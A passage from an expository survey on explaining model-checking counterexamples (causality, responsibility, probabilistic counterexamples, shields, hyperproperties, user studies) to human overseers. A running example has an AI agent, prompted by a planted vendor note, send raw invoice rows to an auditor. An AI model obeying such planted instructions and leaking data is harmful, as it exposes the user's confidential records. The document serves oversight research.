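In this small model, the three causes are the same as the contrastive explanations that Fionda and colleagues' method would give. They are easier to act on than the older definition's separate verdicts because each lists all the changes that must be made together: not opening the table, not sending the message, or correcting both copies.

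Contingencies also help when one event produces a result before another event can. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it a moment before Billy's would have. A model that records only the two throws treats them identically, just as the leak equation treats the two copies identically. The usual remedy is to add variables for whose rock hits the bottle. Billy's rock did not hit it, and the 2015 definition allows that fact to be held fixed. With it fixed, the bottle survives if Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw is a cause, while no choice of facts to hold fixed makes Billy's throw a cause.

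Suppose a scheduled job would have shared the invoice table with the auditor at midnight if no report had arrived. The agent's message would not count as a cause under the but-for test, because the auditor would have had the rows by morning without it. The message counts as a cause again if we hold fixed the fact that the job never shared the table.

### Red dots on a trace

*Explaining a Counterexample Using Causality* (Beer, Ben-David and colleagues, 2009) applied the 2001 definition to counterexamples in RuleBase PE, IBM's hardware verification platform. Its users are typically engineers who write the specifications but did not design the chip. When a check fails, they want to know when it failed and which of several conditions was responsible. The tool displays the trace as a timing diagram and puts a red dot on every signal value it identifies as a cause.

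Each variable in the causal model is the value of one signal in one state. A variable is a cause if flipping it, possibly after flipping some others, stops the trace from proving the formula false. For example, the formula `G(a ∧ b ∧ c)` requires three signals to be true in every state. If all three are false at the start, correcting any one of them still leaves the formula violated, so the but-for test finds no cause. The tool marks all three as causes, since correcting each one would remove the violation if the other two were already correct. By Chockler and Halpern's measure, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/3.

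Finding the exact set of causes is NP-complete even for a single trace. Engineers use the tool interactively, so Beer and colleagues compute an approximation in one pass, in time proportional to the length of the trace and of the formula. The algorithm starts with the whole formula and works inwards. It ignores any part that is true at the current state, follows the parts that are false, and marks the signals that have the wrong value. It deals only with the first failure, which the researchers think interests users most.

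The approximation can mark values that are not causes. For a rule of the form "a until (b until c)", it put a dot on a value of b that did not meet the researchers' definition of a cause. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that the approximate and exact sets differ only on contrived examples, and that RuleBase users rely on the feature extensively.

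The method needs only the trace and the formula, so it works with any model checker. If the auditor rule is `G(¬raw_attached ∧ ¬raw_in_text)`, the tool would put two dots at s8, one for each copy, and an overseer would see at once that removing the attachment is not enough. But relying only on the trace and the formula also limits what the method can explain. As with Fionda and colleagues' method, it would put no dot at e1 or e5, because the rule doesn't mention those events.

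### Causes that involve order or repetition

Whether events cause a violation can depend on their order. If the agent had sent report.csv before writing the raw rows to it, the run would have contained the same opening, writing and sending, but no leak.

Causality checking searches a model for ordered sequences of events that lead to a violation. Caltais, Guetlein and Leue (2019), in *Causality for General LTL-definable Properties*, write these sequences in Event Order Logic, whose formulas can require that one event follow another. For example, a formula can require that the agent opens the table, then writes raw rows, then sends the file. This formula describes what the researchers call a causality class, a group of counterexamples that reach the violation in the same way and differ only in inessential events. An overseer could read the formula instead of many similar runs.

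The logic can also require that something not happen during an interval. If masking the values between e1 and e5 would have prevented the leak, the absence of masking is part of the explanation.

Some violations result from events that recur forever. Caltais and colleagues describe an elevator that serves floors 0, 1 and 2 and always goes to the lower of two requested floors first. Someone presses the button on floor 2, but people on floors 0 and 1 keep pressing theirs, so the elevator never reaches floor 2. This breaks a liveness property, so the researchers add an operator for events that happen infinitely often. Their guarantees that the method finds the right causes require a complete list of good and bad traces, which is hard to produce for an agent that can write any text at any step.

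*Synthesis of Temporal Causality* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and colleagues, 2024) makes the cause itself a temporal property. The advantage is clearest when a signal p should eventually become true but never does. By Beer and colleagues' definition, the value of p in each of infinitely many states is a cause, whereas the single property `G ¬p` (p is always false) covers them all. Previous algorithms could check a proposed cause, or find one by going through candidates, but the search was complete only for a small class of effects. The 2024 algorithm is the first complete one for all ω-regular effects, which include everything that linear temporal logic can express. It can return the cause as a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that accepts or rejects infinite runs, which most overseers would need translated into a more familiar form.

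Timing can also be a cause. In *Counterfactual Explanations for MITL Violations* (Finkbeiner, Jahn and Siber, 2024), two processes must never be in a critical section at the same time, and each stays there for three time units after entering. The first enters at time 1 and the second at time 2, which breaks the rule. One cause is that the second process waited only two units. Another is that the first process entered at all. The but-for test has difficulty isolating this second cause because processes enter and leave with the same switch action. If the first process skips its first switch, its second switch takes it in instead of out, while the other process is still there. The test therefore has to change something else as well, and returns two facts. A contingency that makes the second switch take the process out, as it actually did, reduces this cause to the first entry alone.

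Coenen and colleagues (2022) extend actual causes to rules that compare several runs.

### How the model and the distance change the answer

The choice of variables can change what counts as a cause even if the model's predictions stay the same. Halpern shows this with a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match would have started. In the auditor case, the equivalent change is to add a variable for rows that arrive only in the text:

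`text_only = text ∧ ¬file`

`leak = open ∧ send ∧ (file ∨ text_only)`

This model predicts a leak in exactly the same circumstances as the original. But `text_only` was 0 in the actual run, because the file also contained the rows. The 2015 definition allows it to stay at 0 when `file` is set to 0, which prevents the leak. The attachment therefore becomes a cause on its own, and the message text is no longer part of any cause. An overseer who acted on this result would correct the attachment and still send the raw rows in the message text.

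Halpern considers this sensitivity a feature, because someone who adds such a variable wants to know whether the outcome came about through the file. This defence is reasonable when the person asking the question also builds the model, but an overseer who receives only the answer may not know which question it addresses. The practical safeguard is to make the proposed correction and run the checker again, which would reveal the rows in the text.

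Degrees of responsibility vary in the same way. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy's throw a degree of 1/2 in the model that includes only the two throws, and 1 in the model that also includes hits. If the model with hits assumes that Billy's aim is perfect, so that he can't throw and miss, her degree goes back to 1/2. A display that ranks events by responsibility should therefore let the overseer see the assumptions behind the ranking.

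When a checker finds causes by comparing similar runs, the result depends on how it measures the distance between them. *Counterfactual Causality for Reachability and Safety based on Distance Functions* (Parreaux, Piribauer and Baier, 2023) gives the example of a driver who leaves a highway at exit B, goes straight through a town and gets stuck in traffic on access road B. Other exits can also lead to that road, so exit B was not strictly necessary. But if the distance is the number of positions at which two routes go in different directions, the most similar routes that avoid exit B take exit A or C, go straight and miss the traffic, so taking exit B counts as a cause.

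They also give a system in which a set of states is a cause under this distance but not under one that measures how long two runs agree from the start. In the auditor case, the second distance would again favour a run that changes only e8. They can check causes in polynomial time under both distances, and under a third that allows insertions and deletions, so an overseer's tool could try several and report where the results differ. Groce accepts that no distance is provably best, because explanation is partly a psychological problem.

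### The cost of exact answers

In a model with 100 yes-or-no facts, each candidate cause has 2⁹⁹ possible sets of other facts to change. Checking a cause under the 2001 definition is NP-complete if every variable has two values, and harder in general. Halpern proves that checking is easier in general under the 2015 version, though still intractable in the worst case. *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving* (2019) converts the check into a logic problem for a SAT solver, a program that often solves large instances quickly. The conversion applies to models without feedback in which every variable has two values.

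Chockler also describes reducing the work by looking only for causes above a chosen degree of responsibility. If the threshold is 1/2, a checker needs to consider at most one other change per candidate, or 10,000 combinations for 100 facts. This works well when the most influential causes are the ones that matter, but badly for a leak with many redundant routes. If the agent had sent the rows in three places, each copy would have degree 1/3, and the checker would report opening the table and sending the message as causes but omit all three copies.

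### Causes and blame

The responsibility table gives opening the invoice table a degree of 1 and each forbidden copy only 1/2, although the user asked for the table to be opened and prohibited the copying. An overseer would blame the copying. Chockler and Halpern say that their measure leaves out intentions and available alternatives, both of which matter for moral responsibility. According to Chockler, the measure does qualitatively match how people assign responsibility. That supports using the degree to compare cases such as a 6–5 and an 11–0 vote, but not to decide which action was wrong.

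One remedy is to add information about what is normal. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) calls the mismatch with people's intuitions a serious defect of the original definition and repairs it with a theory of defaults. Halpern's later work with Christopher Hitchcock excludes contingencies that are less normal than what actually happened. In the auditor case, the task requires opening the table, so someone could rank a run in which the agent never opens it as abnormal and a run in which the agent reports only totals as normal. Copying would then still count as a cause, but opening the table would not. The ranking has to come from the user's instructions or another source of norms, because the trace does not contain it.

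Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which depends on what someone knew before acting. It is the person's average degree of responsibility across the situations they considered possible, weighted by how likely they thought each one was. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. That marksman has responsibility 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. One can also calculate blame from what someone should have known, as a court might for a doctor who failed to check a patient's blood pressure. If another program had written report.csv and labelled it "totals", an agent that sent it would still have responsibility 1 for the leak, but much less blame.

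The planted vendor note, which delta debugging removed, can still count as a cause if the model includes its influence on the agent. Suppose the agent makes both copies because of the note and would otherwise have written only totals. The equations are then `file = note` and `text = note`. Removing the note prevents both copies, so it passes the but-for test and has degree 1. This shows the overseer the fault that would produce the next leak. But the result depends on those two equations being right, and whoever writes them has to know what the agent would have done without reading the note.

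## What can be shown when the danger lies in many possible futures?

The methods for finding causes mostly start from one failing run, but for some rules, no single run can prove a violation. These include rules about what remains possible, limits on the probability of harm, and rules that compare runs. For these rules, a checker has to return several runs or part of the model. Each way of condensing this evidence for an overseer leaves something out.

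### Rules about what remains possible

In the auditor case, suppose the user wants the report's destination to be settled by the time they approve the plan. After approval, either the report can never go to the auditor or it can never go to the company archive:

`AG(approved → (AG ¬to_auditor ∨ AG ¬to_archive))`

If the agent sends the report to only one place per run, no run breaks this rule by itself. The counterexample is a path that reaches a state after approval and then splits into two branches, one leading to the auditor and the other to the archive. Clarke, Jha and colleagues showed in *Tree-like Counterexamples in Model Checking* (2002) that counterexamples to rules about every continuation generally have this tree-like form. A small tree is easy to check because each route through it is an ordinary run.

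Evidence may also need branches to show what someone cannot know. In an example from *Rich Counter-Examples* (2012), Bob may ask three questions to find out whether a number is prime. To show that he can fail, the evidence needs a path where he never finds out. For every state on that path, it also needs two states that look the same to Bob, one where the number is prime and one where it is not. An overseer is in Bob's position if the log looks the same whether or not report.csv contains raw rows.

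To refute the earlier rule `AG EF done`, that the agent can always still finish the job properly, the evidence has to show that no continuation after e8 reaches `done`. Sometimes one reason covers every continuation. Once the auditor has the raw rows, `sent_raw` stays true forever, and `done` requires it to be false. An overseer who accepts these two statements doesn't need to see any branches. But if different continuations fail for different reasons, the evidence has to cover each reason.

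### Adding up unsafe paths

A user might accept some risk of a leak but set a limit on it. To check such a limit, a checker can use a Markov chain, a model that gives each transition a probability. Han, Katoen and Damman (2009), in *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking*, define a counterexample to the limit λ as a set C of unsafe paths whose total probability exceeds it:

`P(C) = Σ P(π) > λ`, summing over the paths π in C

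A path's probability is the product of its transition probabilities. Each path ends at the first bad state it reaches, so adding the path probabilities counts no outcome twice.

Suppose the agent prepares its report in rounds. In each round, it sends the raw rows with probability 0.01, discards its draft and tries again with probability 0.9, or sends only totals and stops with probability 0.09. The total probability x that it eventually sends the raw rows satisfies `x = 0.01 + 0.9x`, so x is 0.1. This exceeds a limit of 0.09, even though the most probable unsafe path has probability 0.01.

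| Round in which the leak happens | Probability of this path | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 2 | 0.0090 | 0.0190 |
| 3 | 0.0081 | 0.0271 |
| … | … | … |
| 21 | 0.0012 | 0.0891 |
| 22 | 0.0011 | 0.0902 |

The counterexample therefore needs 22 paths, which differ only in the number of retries. With a limit of 0.099, it would need 44. If the risk had to be strictly below 0.1, no finite set of paths would be enough, because their total probability approaches 0.1 without reaching it.

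Han and colleagues collect the paths with a method from route planning. They give each transition of probability p the length `−log p`, which turns products of probabilities into sums of lengths, so the most probable path becomes the shortest one. A standard algorithm then finds the shortest path, the second shortest and so on, until the total probability of the paths found exceeds the limit. The resulting set contains as few paths as possible and has the highest total probability of any set of that size.

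Even the smallest set of paths can be very large. Han and colleagues studied a protocol in which computers elect a leader by picking random numbers. The computer with the highest number that no other computer picked wins, and if every number picked is shared, they all pick again. With four computers and two numbers to choose from, their formula gives 8 paths that elect a leader in the first round, 64 in the second and 512 in the third. They conclude that users could not understand such a counterexample and propose replacing the list of paths with a regular expression, a pattern that describes many paths at once.

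For the retrying agent, the pattern is `retry* leak`, where the star means "any number of times, including none". A starred part with probability p contributes a factor of 1/(1−p), so the pattern has probability `1/(1−0.9) × 0.01 = 0.1`. This short pattern covers every unsafe path. Complicated models can still produce long patterns, and no efficient algorithm can reliably find one close to the shortest length.

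*Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking* (Andrés, D'Argenio and van Rossum, 2008) instead groups paths that behave alike outside loops. The method replaces each loop with direct transitions to its exits, which here would be a leak with probability 0.1 and a safe ending with probability 0.9. An overseer who saw only those two transitions would know the correct risk but not that it comes from repeated attempts.

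### Critical subsystems

A critical subsystem is a part of the model in which the probability of reaching a bad state already exceeds the limit, even if every path that leaves this part counts as safe. It keeps the loop visible. For the retrying agent, it consists of a drafting state, a leaked state, the loop that returns to drafting and the transition to the leak. An overseer can see from this small diagram that limiting the retries would lower the risk. With at most five rounds, for example, it falls to about 4%.

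Ábrahám, Becker and colleagues (2014), in *Counterexample Generation for Discrete-Time Markov Models*, describe how to find a smallest critical subsystem with an optimisation program. For each state, x is 1 if the program keeps the state and 0 if it drops it, and p is the probability of reaching a bad state from there through the states it keeps. In the example, the program minimises `x_draft + x_leak − ½ p_draft` under these constraints:

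- `p_leak = x_leak`
- `p_draft ≤ x_draft`
- `p_draft ≤ 0.9 p_draft + 0.01 p_leak`
- `p_draft > 0.09`

Dropping either state would force `p_draft` to 0, so the program keeps both. The third constraint then allows `p_draft` to rise to 0.1. The term `−½ p_draft` makes the program choose the most probable of several equally small subsystems.

Finding the smallest subsystem is NP-complete even for models without loops, according to *Witnessing Subsystems for Probabilistic Systems with Low Tree Width* (2021). A faster method adds the states on likely unsafe paths until the subsystem's probability of reaching an unsafe state exceeds the limit, but it may not find the smallest subsystem. More recent work, such as *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025), deals with several requirements at once.

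A subsystem shows where the agent can go, but an overseer may struggle to tell which events have to come first, especially if there are several loops. Ábrahám and colleagues describe Leitner-Fischer and Leue's method for making this clearer, which turns unsafe paths into a fault tree. The tree has one subtree for each cause, labelled with its probability, and marks the events whose order matters.

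Small subsystems can also leave out rare but severe outcomes. Suppose the agent also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of publishing the whole invoice table online. If the rule counts publication the same as any other leak, the smallest subsystem will omit it, because the retry loop alone exceeds the limit. To get evidence about publication, the user needs a separate rule with a much lower limit.

### The few choices that matter

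In a Markov chain, chance alone determines the next state. A Markov decision process adds a choice of action in each state before chance determines the next one. A strategy specifies which action to take in every state. If a rule limits the risk whatever choices the agent makes, a counterexample consists of a strategy that exceeds the limit and enough of its unsafe paths to show that it does. A table of such a strategy can have millions of rows.

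Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues condense the table into a decision tree in *Counterexample Explanation by Learning Small Strategies in Markov Decision Processes* (2015). They start with a strategy close to the most dangerous one and allow it to leave several equally good actions open. They then weight each state by how likely the strategy is to visit it, ignoring states that never lead to the error. A learning algorithm builds a tree that concentrates on the most heavily weighted decisions. In the form defined in *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025), each branching point compares one variable with a number, and each endpoint names an action.

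In the auditor case, suppose the agent writes raw rows only after reading the planted note. A decision tree for the dangerous strategy needs two questions. The first is whether report.csv holds raw rows. If it does, the agent sends it. If it doesn't, the second question is whether the agent has read the note. If it has, it writes the raw rows, and otherwise it reads the note. The tree omits the exchange rates, the progress log and the file-size check. It also omits the order of events, which the overseer has to work out by following the tree from one state to the next.

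Brázdil and colleagues produced trees with a few dozen nodes, even for some systems too large to fit in memory. They argue that a simple strategy that causes the error slightly less often is more useful for debugging than a huge description of the most dangerous one. This makes sense for an engineer, who needs one clear way to reproduce the fault. An overseer deciding whether to let an agent proceed has more reason to worry about the decisions left out.

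*dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) limits the resulting error. The user chooses an allowed error ε, and the tool guarantees that following the tree achieves a probability within ε of the best possible. In the paper's example, a robot on a hillside has to reach a repair site without hitting obstacles, and every move has a 10% chance of sliding it south instead. The older version of the tool needed 33 nodes to describe the best strategy. Leaving out irrelevant decisions, such as those in places the robot never reaches, cut the tree to 21 nodes with no loss of performance. Allowing an error of 0.001 cut it to five nodes, with the robot directed up to the top edge, then right, then down.

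The five-node tree is much easier to remember, but a robot that follows it may slide repeatedly while going up and hit an obstacle. With an error ε of 0.01, Kinská and colleagues obtained single-node trees, which recommend one action everywhere, for nearly half of their test problems. If a user will accept a leak in only one run in a thousand, an error of 0.01 could hide a risk ten times as high as the user accepts.

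### Explaining why a shield blocks an action

A shield is a program that blocks an agent's unsafe actions while it runs. It typically uses a large table of the actions permitted in each state, which is as hard to read as a strategy. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain the shield's decisions with a series of smaller trees. They first calculate the risk of taking action a in state s, with h steps remaining:

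`risk(s,a,h) = Σ P(s,a,s′) × risk(s′,h−1)`, summing over the possible next states s′

Here `risk(s′,h−1)` is the lowest probability of a violation that any strategy could achieve from s′. The shield permits actions whose risk is at or below a threshold. A state is safe if every action meets the threshold, critical if only some do, dangerous if none do, and unsafe if the violation has already occurred.

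In one of their examples, a vehicle is at position 3, an obstacle is at position 7, and the operator asks why the vehicle may not keep its speed:

1. A decision tree built in advance classifies the state as critical, because the distance to the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres.
2. A second decision tree, for critical states, shows that only braking is safe, because the distance is less than 5 metres.
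3. A tree of possible runs shows that keeping the speed would take the vehicle to position 5, from which even braking would end in a collision within two steps.

The tree of runs comes from the same kind of search that Han and colleagues used. The search collects the most probable unsafe runs until their combined probability reaches the threshold, then merges their shared beginnings. Unlike the decision trees, the tree of runs gives the overseer specific runs to check.

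For a three-lane motorway where the car can change speed, the shield's table had 232,216 entries, and a single decision tree for the whole shield had 555 nodes. The tree that classifies states had 57 nodes, and the trees that explain the permitted actions had about 45 on average. Rieder and colleagues measure explainability by size and leave a user study to future work, so these results don't show that people understand the trees. The trees are small partly because a person supplied useful quantities, such as the distance to the nearest vehicle.

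If such a shield checked the auditor case at e8, it would classify the state as critical, because sending the file is unsafe but rebuilding it is safe. The second tree would show that the shield blocks sending the file because report.csv holds raw rows. Neither tree would show how the rows got there unless the model's states also recorded the file's lineage.

The risk calculation assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible after the proposed action. If an action is blocked, the risk would be too high even if the agent behaved carefully afterwards, which strengthens the case against it. Approval is less reassuring, because the risk of a permitted action may be low only if the agent is careful later.

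### Sharing responsibility among states

Baier and colleagues start from one failing run and calculate how much each state contributed to the failure. They make the system follow the run except in a chosen set of states, where it may take a different transition. The set is winning if the choices made in those states can guarantee that the system satisfies the rule. A state contributes if adding it turns a losing set into a winning one.

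The share of responsibility is the Shapley value, a measure from game theory. It is the fraction of all possible orders of adding the states in which this state makes the difference:

`Shap(s) = Σ [|C|! × (n−|C|−1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {s}) − v(C)]`, summing over the sets C that do not contain s

Here n is the number of states, and v is 1 for a winning set and 0 for a losing one.

Suppose the agent in the auditor case has a choice in only three states. In s4, just before e5, it can write raw rows or totals. In s7, just before e8, it can send the file or stop. Writing totals in s4 would lead to the third state, t, which is not on the failing run. There it could send the totals or replace them with the raw rows, which would return it to the failing run at s5.

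The result depends on how the agent would behave after leaving the failing run. The optimistic version assumes that its behavior there would help satisfy the rule, while the pessimistic version assumes that it would work against the rule except in states that belong to C.

| State | Optimistic share | Pessimistic share |
|---|---|---|
| s4, where the agent chooses what to write | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| s7, where it chooses whether to send | 1/2 | 2/3 |
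| t, where it could still put the raw rows back | 0 | 1/6 |

In the optimistic version, changing the choice at either s4 or s7 prevents the leak. In the pessimistic version, changing the choice at s7 is still enough, but changing it at s4 works only if the choice at t changes too. In this version, the three changes can be added one at a time in six orders. The change at s7 is the one that first prevents the leak in four of them, and the changes at s4 and t are each the one in one order.

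The shares add up to 1, unlike the degrees of responsibility in the earlier example, which added up to 3. Baier and colleagues also point out that the degree 1/(k+1) depends only on the smallest set of other changes needed. A state that makes the difference in hundreds of slightly larger sets can therefore get a lower degree than one that does so in a single smaller set. The Shapley value accounts for all these sets.

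For an agent that has read a planted instruction, the pessimistic assumption may be more realistic, because the agent could still obey the instruction after writing totals. But pessimistic shares are harder to compute. Under a safety rule, a checker can calculate the optimistic shares in polynomial time, while deciding whether a state has any pessimistic share is NP-complete. Baier and colleagues reduce the work by gradually narrowing down which states can have a share. This made the calculation several orders of magnitude faster for large models with few responsible states. By also grouping related states, they located an error in a model of a medical laboratory.

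These shares remain tied to a run that the overseer can check, but they do not show which alternative action would have prevented the failure or reveal other dangerous runs. The overseer still needs to see the run itself and the choices available at the responsible states.

### Rules that compare runs

Suppose the agent sends the auditor only totals but lists the vendors in order of their largest single invoice. No raw rows leave the company, so every run satisfies `G ¬sent_raw`, but the order still reveals something about the invoices. To show the leak, the checker needs two runs with the same totals but different invoices. If the auditor receives different messages in the two runs, the secret data has affected the public output.

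A rule about sets of runs is called a hyperproperty. The one needed here, observational determinism, requires any two runs with the same public inputs to have the same public outputs:

`∀π ∀π′. G(in_π ↔ in_π′) → G(out_π ↔ out_π′)`

The symbols `∀π ∀π′` mean "for every pair of runs". In the auditor case, the totals would count as public input and the individual invoices as secret input.

Even a small counterexample of this kind is tedious to read. *Visual Analysis of Hyperproperties for Understanding Model Checking Results*, by Horak, Coenen and colleagues, describes a controller that gives two processes turns at a shared resource. It should treat them symmetrically, but it always serves process 0 first when both request the resource at the start. The model checker's output for this small system is 140 lines long, and a designer might copy the values by hand into a table to compare the runs.

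The HyperVis tool presents a counterexample in five linked views: the formula, a diagram of the system's states, a table of the runs, a compact timeline and a written explanation. It finds the values that contributed to the violation and highlights them across the views. The user can step through the runs as in a debugger, then edit the system or the formula and rerun the check.

Like the red dots in IBM's tool, the highlighting covers only values that the formula mentions. In a leak, the formula typically mentions the public inputs and outputs, while the cause may be a secret input. Coenen, Dachselt and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Hyperproperty Violations*, address this by extending the Halpern-Pearl definition of causes to sets of runs. In their example, neither run has any public input:

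| Step | Secret input in run 1 | Public output in run 1 | Secret input in run 2 | Public output in run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Absent | Off | Present | Off |
| 1 | Absent | On | Present | Off |
| 2 | Irrelevant | On | Irrelevant | On |

The public outputs differ at step 1 because run 2 had a secret input at step 0. Without that input, the output would come on at step 1, but the secret input at step 1 would then turn it off at step 2, where run 1 has it on, so the runs would still differ. The definition allows the output at step 2 to stay on, as it actually was, which removes the violation and makes the secret input at step 0 a cause. But a designer who fixed only this dependence would still have a leak one step later.

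Coenen and colleagues look for causes only among the inputs, and explain only violations that a set of specific runs can demonstrate. Some hyperproperties require that a matching run exist in the system. To show that such a hyperproperty is violated, a checker has to prove that no run matches, which again requires evidence about the whole model.

Checking a violation against an agent's log is also difficult, because the log contains only one of the two runs. Someone would have to produce the other by changing the invoices, keeping the totals the same, and running the agent again. A language-model agent might also order the vendors differently by chance, so they would need several runs with each set of invoices.

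## Do engineers understand explained counterexamples better?

Researchers have mostly judged their methods for condensing counterexamples by size, speed and mathematical guarantees. Few have tested whether people understand the condensed counterexamples. Existing experiments suggest that explanations can help engineers, but that some natural simplifications mislead them.

### Many displays, few tests with readers

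Of the 116 publications that Kaleeswaran and colleagues reviewed, 54 present counterexamples as diagrams, 35 as edited traces, 17 as text, 5 as tables, and 5 as tables combined with diagrams. The reviewers note a lack of user studies and quote conflicting opinions about the formats. One group calls a table of values much more readable than the model checker's own output, while another considers tables hard to read. A third group, working on railway signalling, rejected animation because viewers would see two trains on the same stretch of track and might mistake that for the error.

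The case for shortening counterexamples also rests largely on plausibility. Of the 54 publications that process a counterexample before displaying it, 38 minimise it. This only shows what researchers expect to work, though the reviewers take it as support for their hypothesis that highlighting the essential states and variables helps non-experts.

Testing a tool on a realistic system doesn't show whether it helps engineers understand counterexamples either. Oeritte (Ovsiannikova, Buzhinsky and colleagues, 2021) is a tool that traces a wrong value backwards through a block diagram of the system, so it uses the model as well as the formula, unlike the red dots in IBM's tool. Ovsiannikova and colleagues applied it to an industrial-sized safety control system from a nuclear power plant. This shows that the method can handle a large model, but someone would have to compare analysts working with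 and without it to learn how much it helps.

Horak and colleagues watched people use HyperVis, their tool for rules that compare runs. Six experts in model checking each spent about an hour with it, thinking aloud as they worked through three counterexamples, the largest with 29 time steps and 50 variables. All six found every violation and appreciated the highlighting of the values responsible. Most started from the written explanation, but one preferred the tool's other views. The sessions show that experts can work with HyperVis, but nobody tried the same counterexamples without it, so we don't know whether they would have done worse with plain text.

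### Before and after at Bosch

The most detailed evidence from industry comes from *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2023), which reports a survey of 41 automotive engineers at Bosch and an experiment with 13. All had some knowledge of formal methods.

Of the 39 engineers surveyed who rated how hard it was to understand an inconsistency in a specification, 30 called it at least slightly hard, including 7 of the 11 who considered themselves experts. One expert wrote of temporal-logic formulas, "Often you just think you understood correctly what they mean". Still, 34 of the 41 engineers thought formal methods were at least probably usable in real development, and 23 said that more understandable notation would definitely increase their use.

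The experiment concerned a common design task, in which engineers divide a component into parts and divide its requirements among them. A model checker can test whether the parts' guarantees together imply the component's guarantees. In the first test, the 13 participants studied a model checker's raw output for a simple airbag system. They then watched a video about the researchers' explanation method. In the second test, within fifteen days of the first, they received an explained counterexample for a commercial Bosch electronic power steering system.

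The explanation named the conflicting guarantees and their components in near-English sentences. It also marked the faulty state and gave the expected value: one of the two steering channels was passive when it should have been in control.

| Result, out of 13 engineers | Raw output, airbag | Explanation, power steering |
|---|---|---|
| Identified both inconsistent components | 8 | 10 |
| Identified all the inconsistent specifications | 4 | 9 |
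| Gave the correct reason for the inconsistency | 4 | 11 |
| Proposed a correct fix | 4 | 9 |
| Thought they had understood the result | 6 | 12 |
| Agreed that it made them confident they understood | 6 | 13 |

The counts for reasons and fixes include only engineers who had identified at least some of the inconsistent specifications.

These improvements are large, but the first two tasks partly tested whether engineers could find the answer in the text, because the explanation stated which components and specifications were inconsistent. Finding a fix is a better test of understanding because the explanation did not supply one. Two participants said that this was still hard.

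Without a control group, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the explanation. The engineers had already practised on one counterexample, and a control group that received raw output both times would have shown how much people improve through practice alone. The engineers also knew that the researchers had developed the method they were rating. Other differences worked against the explanation, as seven participants found the steering system difficult, compared with two for the airbag, and the researchers had made the raw output easier by highlighting the inconsistent specifications.

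The engineers' opinions are weaker evidence than their answers. Nine of the 13 agreed that the raw output let them understand the inconsistencies, but only four identified all the inconsistent specifications. With the explanation, all 13 said they were more confident that they really understood, but two did not give the correct reason and four did not propose a correct fix. The evidence that explanations save time is also opinion. Six engineers thought the raw output could save them time, and all 13 thought the explanation could.

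### Minimal examples can narrow attention

In *User Studies of Principled Model Finder Output*, Danas, Nelson and colleagues tested the assumption that an example is easier to learn from when it contains nothing superfluous. Their participants were about 60 computer science students who used Alloy, a tool that searches for examples and counterexamples of a specification.

The students had specified a program that frees a piece of memory once nothing refers to it. This method fails when unused pieces of memory refer to one another in a circle, because something still refers to each piece. The students had to write a constraint that banned every such circle. One group of 35 saw only minimal counterexamples, and another of 25 saw only maximal ones, which contain as much as the size limit allows.

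In the minimal group, 28 of the 35 students gave up on this output and switched back to ordinary Alloy, as did 10 of the 25 in the maximal group. Of the seven who continued with minimal counterexamples, three banned all circles, three banned only pieces of memory that referred to themselves, and one proposed something irrelevant. Banning only self-references is an understandable mistake, because a self-reference is the smallest possible circle and the minimal counterexamples drew attention to it. Of the 15 who continued with maximal counterexamples, only 2 banned all circles, and 8 proposed something irrelevant. Because so many students switched back, the study can't show which of the two kinds of output is better, or that either is worse than ordinary counterexamples.

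The same mistake could occur in the auditor case. An overseer who sees only the minimal set of steps (opening the table, writing raw rows to report.csv and sending the file) might forbid attachments, and the agent could then paste the rows into the message. The minimal set is correct evidence of one violation, but it doesn't show how far the problem extends.

Danas and colleagues also compared two ways of highlighting the parts of a specification responsible for a result. In one specification, a cat called Kitty Bacon could never join a club for his own friends and their connections. An unsatisfiable core highlights a set of constraints that together make his membership impossible in every case. Provenance highlights only the constraints that exclude him in the example on screen, so it marked less of the specification. Students had to pick the one correct edit out of three.

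| Students' choice | Unsatisfiable core (28 students) | Provenance (35 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct edit | 22 (79%) | 23 (66%) |
| Edit that broke another definition | 0 | 6 (17%) |
| Edit that allowed cats to befriend themselves | 1 (4%) | 0 |
| No edit | 5 (18%) | 6 (17%) |

The core highlighted a rule against befriending oneself, which Danas and colleagues had considered extraneous. They suspect that seeing the rule made students consider the whole specification and avoid the edit that would have broken another definition. So a method that keeps only what is needed to prove a violation may remove something that helps people choose a repair.

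Paid online workers showed the opposite pattern. They read simpler specifications in plain English and had to say which constraint ruled out a forbidden situation. For an address-book specification, 25 of 46 workers answered correctly with provenance, compared with 9 of 49 with the core. For a grade-book specification, 32 of 44 answered correctly with provenance, compared with 23 of 53 with the core. Even the scores with provenance were low. In the address-book case, provenance highlighted a single constraint, and 46% of the workers who saw it still chose another.

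The workers and students had different training, materials and tasks, so the reversal has several possible explanations. One is that narrow evidence helps people identify which rule was broken, while broader evidence helps them decide what to change.

Other studies of which examples to show people also have mixed results. The crowd-sourced studies in *User Evaluation Framework for Model Finding Research* suggest that minimal counterexamples help in some cases and harm in others. *Applying Cognitive Principles* (Dyer, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) found that also showing examples that fail the constraints helped in certain settings, but the effects of showing several examples at once were less clear. For an overseer, the equivalent of an example that fails the constraints would be a version of the run in which report.csv holds only totals.

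### Finding the faulty line is not enough

Many debugging tools rank the lines of a program by how likely they are to contain the fault. Researchers often evaluate these tools by the rank of the faulty line, assuming that a programmer will work down the list and recognise the fault when they reach it. Parnin and Orso tested that assumption in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (2011) with graduate students, some of whom had worked in industry.

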